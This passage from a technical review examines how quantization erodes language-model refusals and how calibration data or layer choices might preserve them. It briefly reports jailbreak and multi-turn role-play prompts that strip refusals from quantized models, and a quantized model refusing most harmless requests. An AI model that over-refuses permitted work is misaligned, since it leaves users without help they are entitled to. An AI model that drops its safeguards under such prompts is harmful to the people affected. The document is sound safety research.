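Cutting each reply after its fifth token more than doubles the opening tokens' share of the calibration set. Neither GPTQ nor AWQ needs complete replies. If the request and the markers take 30 tokens, a shortened pair has 35, so filling 25% of the set takes about 1,870 pairs, and the opening tokens make up 3.6% of the set. This requires more than twice as many harmful requests, and the set no longer contains activations from later in a refusal.

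A modified version of GPTQ could give these tokens more weight without requiring more requests. For example, 128 pairs contain 640 opening tokens, and counting each one 16 times would give them as much weight as 10,240 ordinary tokens. Nobody appears to have tested this for refusals.

### How many different requests

Repeating the same pairs also raises their share of the calibration set. Six copies of 128 pairs fill 23% of the conventional set but are no more varied than one copy.

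Variety matters most for GPTQ, which estimates how thousands of inputs vary together. Each token can add at most one new direction to the Hessian. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, the first five tokens of 128 refusals cover at most 640 directions, and probably far fewer, because refusals tend to begin with the same few words. Covering every direction with these opening tokens alone would take at least 820 pairs. Fewer may be enough if refusal depends on only a few directions, but a few dozen pairs are likely to give a noisy estimate.

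Yang and colleagues give a formula for how easily a random sample misses something rare. If a fraction ρ of the available examples belongs to some kind, a sample of n examples contains none of that kind with probability

(1 − ρ)ⁿ

With 128 randomly chosen harmful requests, a kind of request that makes up 1% of the collection is missing 28% of the time. Getting the risk of missing it below 5% takes 299 requests. A user who selects a few requests of each kind can cover them all with a much smaller set.

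Published experiments don't show that more examples help. Yang and colleagues tried GPTQ sets of 64, 128 and 256 examples, each half borderline questions. The quantized copies made the same decision as the original on 82.5%, 81.4% and 82.4% of test questions. By comparison, replacing WikiText with question-answering text raised agreement by about eight points. For pruning, Williams and Aletras cite earlier findings that SparseGPT stops improving at 128 examples and that Wanda needs as few as eight. Li and colleagues found that safety peaked at 64 samples, also with pruning.

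Researchers use 128 calibration examples partly because earlier papers did. *LSSF* (2026), a study of how to restore safety in fine-tuned models, uses 128 by default to match the setup of an earlier paper. Most of the evidence for this number measures perplexity or average accuracy, which depend on how a model handles common text. It does not show that 128 examples are enough to preserve a behaviour that occurs at a few tokens in a particular kind of conversation.

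Suitable requests are also limited. AdvBench has 520, which is 300 too few to fill 25% of the calibration data with 80-token pairs, even if none are kept for testing.

### Building the set

The simplest way to get refusals is to generate them with the original model, as Chhabra and Khalili did for Llama-2-7B-Chat. Calibration then uses the activations that occur when this model declines. A stock refusal such as "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" may be wording the model rarely uses, and repeating it after every request makes the calibration set less varied. Generating 819 short refusals takes little computing time.

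Experiments with ordinary text give this approach some support. Williams and colleagues had models write their own calibration text, starting from only the beginning-of-sequence token. On Gemma 2B with GPTQ, this text gave the highest accuracy of five sources, 59.9% compared with 58.7% for C4. But on Mistral 7B it gave the lowest, 65.9% compared with 66.8%. A model's own text is not always the best choice, but a refusal it wrote should at least resemble its output in use.

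**Chat template.** The pairs should use the same template and system prompt as the finished model, because a model that processes a request as plain web text may not be in the internal state that normally leads it to refuse. Llama's template inserts a date, which can change from day to day, so Kaya fixed it to make his runs comparable. Yang and colleagues note that their experiments do not separate the effect of formatting from that of selecting borderline questions. Tests of refusal pairs should therefore include a copy of the model calibrated on harmless conversations in the same template. Otherwise, a gain from the template could be mistaken for a gain from the refusals.

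Adding harmless questions that sound dangerous, paired with the model's normal answers, would give the calibration set activations from the other side of the refusal decision. Without these look-alikes, calibration would favor accuracy when the model refuses over accuracy when it answers a similar harmless question. The number of pairs is also a misleading guide to their share of the set, because real answers are longer than refusals. If each look-alike pair is 350 tokens long, 128 of them fill 17% of the conventional set, more than four times the share of 128 refusal pairs. Cutting the answers to the length of the refusals would even out the shares.

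Refusal examples drawn from one benchmark cover one style of request. In Kaya's results, Qwen2.5-3B became more compliant only when the start of its reply was forced, while Llama-3.2-3B shifted on jailbreak prompts without a forced start. Plain requests with plain refusals might miss both situations. A broader set would add disguised requests and, if the original model produces them, replies that start to comply and then refuse.

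**Languages.** Quantization can damage refusals in some languages more than in others. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) compared quantized copies with their originals on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts in several languages. For three models, the GPTQ copies' safety scores on English prompts changed by between −4.6 and +0.5 points. On Korean and Arabic prompts, they fell in every case, by 1.4 to 16.5 points. The AWQ copies followed the same pattern, with losses of at most 7.2 points. The GPTQ copy that lost 16.5 points also dropped 42 points on another measure, so general damage probably explains part of its loss. An evaluation in English can therefore miss most of the damage, though these results do not show that calibrating on Korean refusals would help.

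**Separate test prompts.** The test prompts and reworded versions of them have to stay out of the calibration set, and ideally they come from a different collection. A user who tries several shares and keeps the best one needs a third group of prompts for choosing it, because the best result will be partly due to luck. In Kaya's study, for example, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B seemed to comply more often on 200 development prompts, by about as much as Llama-3.2-3B complied less. On 400 new prompts, Qwen's increase shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

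### The cost in perplexity

No study has measured how much performance a quantized model loses on other text when its calibration data includes refusal pairs. The best available guide is how much quantized models change when other calibration text changes. The most detailed recent figures come from Chimoto and colleagues' language experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One of their calibration mixtures drew 10% of its examples from each of ten languages, so it shows the effect a 10% share can have. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text in each language (lower is better).

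| Test language | GPTQ, English set | GPTQ, one tenth in test language | GPTQ, all in test language | AWQ, English set | AWQ, one tenth in test language | AWQ, all in test language |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 6.69 | 6.19 | 6.41 | 5.94 | 5.93 | 5.91 |
| Swahili | 8.73 | 7.22 | 9.63 | 5.94 | 5.87 | 5.86 |
| Chinese | 12.24 | 10.79 | 11.23 | 9.99 | 9.99 | 9.89 |
| isiXhosa | 89.28 | 77.44 | 79.85 | 66.54 | 65.77 | 64.25 |

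With GPTQ, the mixture did better in all four languages than a set written entirely in the test language. Calibrating only on Swahili even made the model worse at Swahili. This again supports using a modest share of refusals in a varied set, but the mixture had other advantages. It included Zulu, which is closely related to isiXhosa, and nine other languages may have made the Hessian more reliable. A mixture of web text and short, similar refusals would have much less variety.

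With GPTQ, cutting English from the whole calibration set to a tenth of it did not raise English perplexity, which was 8.30 after calibration on English and 8.18 after calibration on the ten-language mixture. Calibrating entirely on Swahili raised it to 9.29, 12% higher than with English. With AWQ, English perplexity stayed between 7.66 and 7.70 whatever the set contained. Replacing 5% or even 25% of the usual text with refusal pairs should therefore cause little increase in general perplexity, provided that the rest stays varied.

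Averaged over all ten languages, changing the calibration set moved GPTQ's perplexity by up to 3.52 points from the English baseline, compared with about 0.35 for AWQ. GPTQ calibrated on English averaged 21.62, worse than the 19.65 of plain 4-bit rounding. Refusals could also end up worse than under plain rounding when GPTQ calibrates on web text. The AWQ copies averaged 14.5 to 15.0, while the 16-bit original scored 15.8. Quantization is unlikely to improve a model that much, so comparisons among the AWQ copies are more reliable than comparisons with the original.

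Results from Kaya's models give another estimate of how much refusal pairs could worsen ordinary conversation. In Qwen2.5-3B, plain rounding raised perplexity on the original model's own replies by about 15%, while AWQ raised it by about 8%. If refusal pairs made the calibration text useless for ordinary conversation, the loss would be around seven percentage points. In Llama-3.2-3B, the increases were 3.9% and 3.3%, so there was almost no calibration benefit to lose.

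### The cost in task accuracy

Williams and Aletras found that the choice of calibration text had a small effect on all nine models they quantized with GPTQ, including LLaMA-7B. For each model, average accuracy differed by at most 0.5 points between the five sources. Quantization itself lowered accuracy by 0.3 to 1.6 points.

Williams and colleagues ran a harsher test by calibrating on random tokens. Gemma 2B scored 60.7% before quantization. With AWQ, it scored 59.3% when calibrated on random tokens and 59.8% with the best of the five sources. With GPTQ, the scores were 57.9% and 59.9%. Across the five models in the study, replacing C4 with random tokens lowered accuracy with AWQ by 0.2 to 1.0 points. Refusal pairs are fluent text, so a small share of them should lower accuracy less than random tokens do on similar tasks.

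More recent work has found larger effects on particular tests.

| Study | Quantizer and models | Change in calibration text | Test | Largest difference in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and Aletras | GPTQ, nine models | Five sources of ordinary text | Average of common tasks | 0.5 |
| Williams and colleagues | AWQ, Gemma 2B | Five sources, including random tokens | Average of common tasks | 0.5 |
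| Williams and colleagues | GPTQ, Gemma 2B | Five sources, including random tokens | Average of common tasks | 2.0 |
| Chimoto and colleagues | GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B | Eight language sets | Choosing the ending of a story | 2.8 |
| Chimoto and colleagues | GPTQ, Llama-3.1-8B | Eight language sets | Multilingual knowledge | 6.2 |
| Yang and colleagues | AWQ, eight models | WikiText or sets with question-answering text | TruthfulQA | 4.9 |

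Yang and colleagues provide the most relevant result, because they chose calibration text to protect one behaviour and measured the effect on others. AWQ copies averaged 53.3% on TruthfulQA when calibrated on WikiText and 48.4% when half the calibration set was borderline questions. The same change raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 69.9% to 71.7%. The losses came mainly from the smaller models. In the three models with seven or eight billion weights, a set that was 75% borderline questions raised average accuracy over three tests from 69.9% to 71.6%.

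Under AWQ, the specialised text also did little for the behaviour it was meant to protect. AWQ copies agreed with the original model on answerability for 84.8% of questions after calibration on WikiText and 85.6% after calibration on the half-borderline set. With GPTQ, WikiText and the best mixture differed by more than ten points. This fits the expectation that refusal pairs would influence AWQ much less than GPTQ.

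Changing the number format may matter more than any choice of calibration text. Yang and colleagues found that copies in NF4, a 4-bit format that needs no calibration, agreed with the original model on 86.4% of questions across six multiple-choice tests, while the best GPTQ calibration set they tested reached 83.6%. A user worried about how refusal pairs would affect a GPTQ copy's general behaviour could first compare it with a copy made without calibration text.

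Including a small share of refusals in a varied calibration set would probably lower scores on common tasks by less than one point. A set made largely of refusals could cause a much larger loss, since one quantized model lost 25 points on HellaSwag after von Rad and colleagues calibrated it on reasoning text.

### Over-refusal and other unmeasured costs

Nobody seems to have measured whether any change to the calibration text for GPTQ or AWQ makes the quantized model refuse more harmless requests. Calibrating on refusal pairs does not train the model to refuse, but it makes the quantized model more accurate on refusals and less accurate on other text, which could include harmless questions that resemble harmful ones.

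Kaya's three 4-bit copies were made without calibration text, and their refusal rates on safe XSTest prompts still changed by between −6.4 and +1.2 points. A test of refusal pairs as calibration data therefore needs to include a copy calibrated on ordinary text, as well as the original model, for comparison.

A model can also refuse more often after quantization while becoming worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. When Xu and colleagues quantized the cache of intermediate results in Yi-1.5-9B to 2 bits, the model declined 85.2% of harmless XSTest prompts, up from 2.0%, but complied with 54.9% of the harmful ones it had previously refused. On some mixtures of prompts, counting all refusals together would have made this model look safer.

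Several other costs remain unmeasured:

- refusals in long conversations, where earlier turns influence the reply
- refusals in languages that the pairs do not cover
- instruction following and the quality of longer answers
- the variation between copies made with different samples of refusal pairs

Calibration on short pairs of requests and refusals may not protect a model in long conversations, because the pairs contain no earlier turns. With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 75% of its refusals in conversations that built up trust, changed the subject or used role play, while Mistral-7B lost none.

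### Finding vulnerable layers takes fewer prompts

Xu and colleagues used as few as 20 prompts in one part of their method. The method uses prompts to diagnose a problem and does not adjust any weights to fit them, so this does not show that 20 refusals are enough for calibration. It first quantizes the cache of one layer at a time, leaves the others at 16 bits, and counts how many of the original model's refusals turn into compliance. The layer with the most changes is the critical one.

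This scan needs at least 50 prompts, because quantizing a single layer often changes only a few replies. If quantizing a layer breaks 5% of refusals, 20 prompts would show no change 36% of the time, compared with 8% for 50 prompts.

The test with 20 prompts comes afterwards and covers only the critical layer. It compares two ways of quantizing that layer's cache, one with a single scale for all channels and one with a separate scale for each:

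reduction = 1 − (flip rate with separate scales) / (flip rate with a single scale)

If a single scale breaks 10 of 20 refusals and separate scales break 2, the reduction is 80%. A reduction above 70% suggests that a few channels with very large values were making the scale too coarse for the channels that matter for refusal, so finer scales should help. A reduction below 30% suggests keeping the layer at 16 bits. Twenty prompts can distinguish such large effects, and Xu and colleagues add more when the uncertainty range includes either threshold. The test predicted the right remedy for all nine main models and one held-out model. The whole procedure takes about 35 minutes on one GPU and recovered up to 97% of the lost refusals.

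The same idea could apply to quantized weights. A user would quantize one layer at a time, find any layer whose quantization removes many refusals, and keep it at higher precision. In a model with 32 equal layers at 4.5 bits per weight, leaving one layer at 16 bits raises the average to 4.9 bits, an 8% increase. The method needs no new calibration text. It would work best when the damage is concentrated in a few layers. Under 3-bit cache quantization, the first layer of Qwen-2.5-7B alone broke 68.8% of refusals, while in Yi-1.5-9B the damage was spread over 33 of 48 layers.

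For 4-bit weights, the counts would be harder to interpret. Xu and colleagues count only changes from refusal to compliance, but in Kaya's 8-bit copies, harmless rounding also causes such changes, balanced by others in the opposite direction. A layer that breaks two-thirds of refusals is clearly vulnerable, but one that breaks 5% may only be adding noise. Telling a vulnerable layer from noise at that level requires counting changes in both directions on several hundred prompts.
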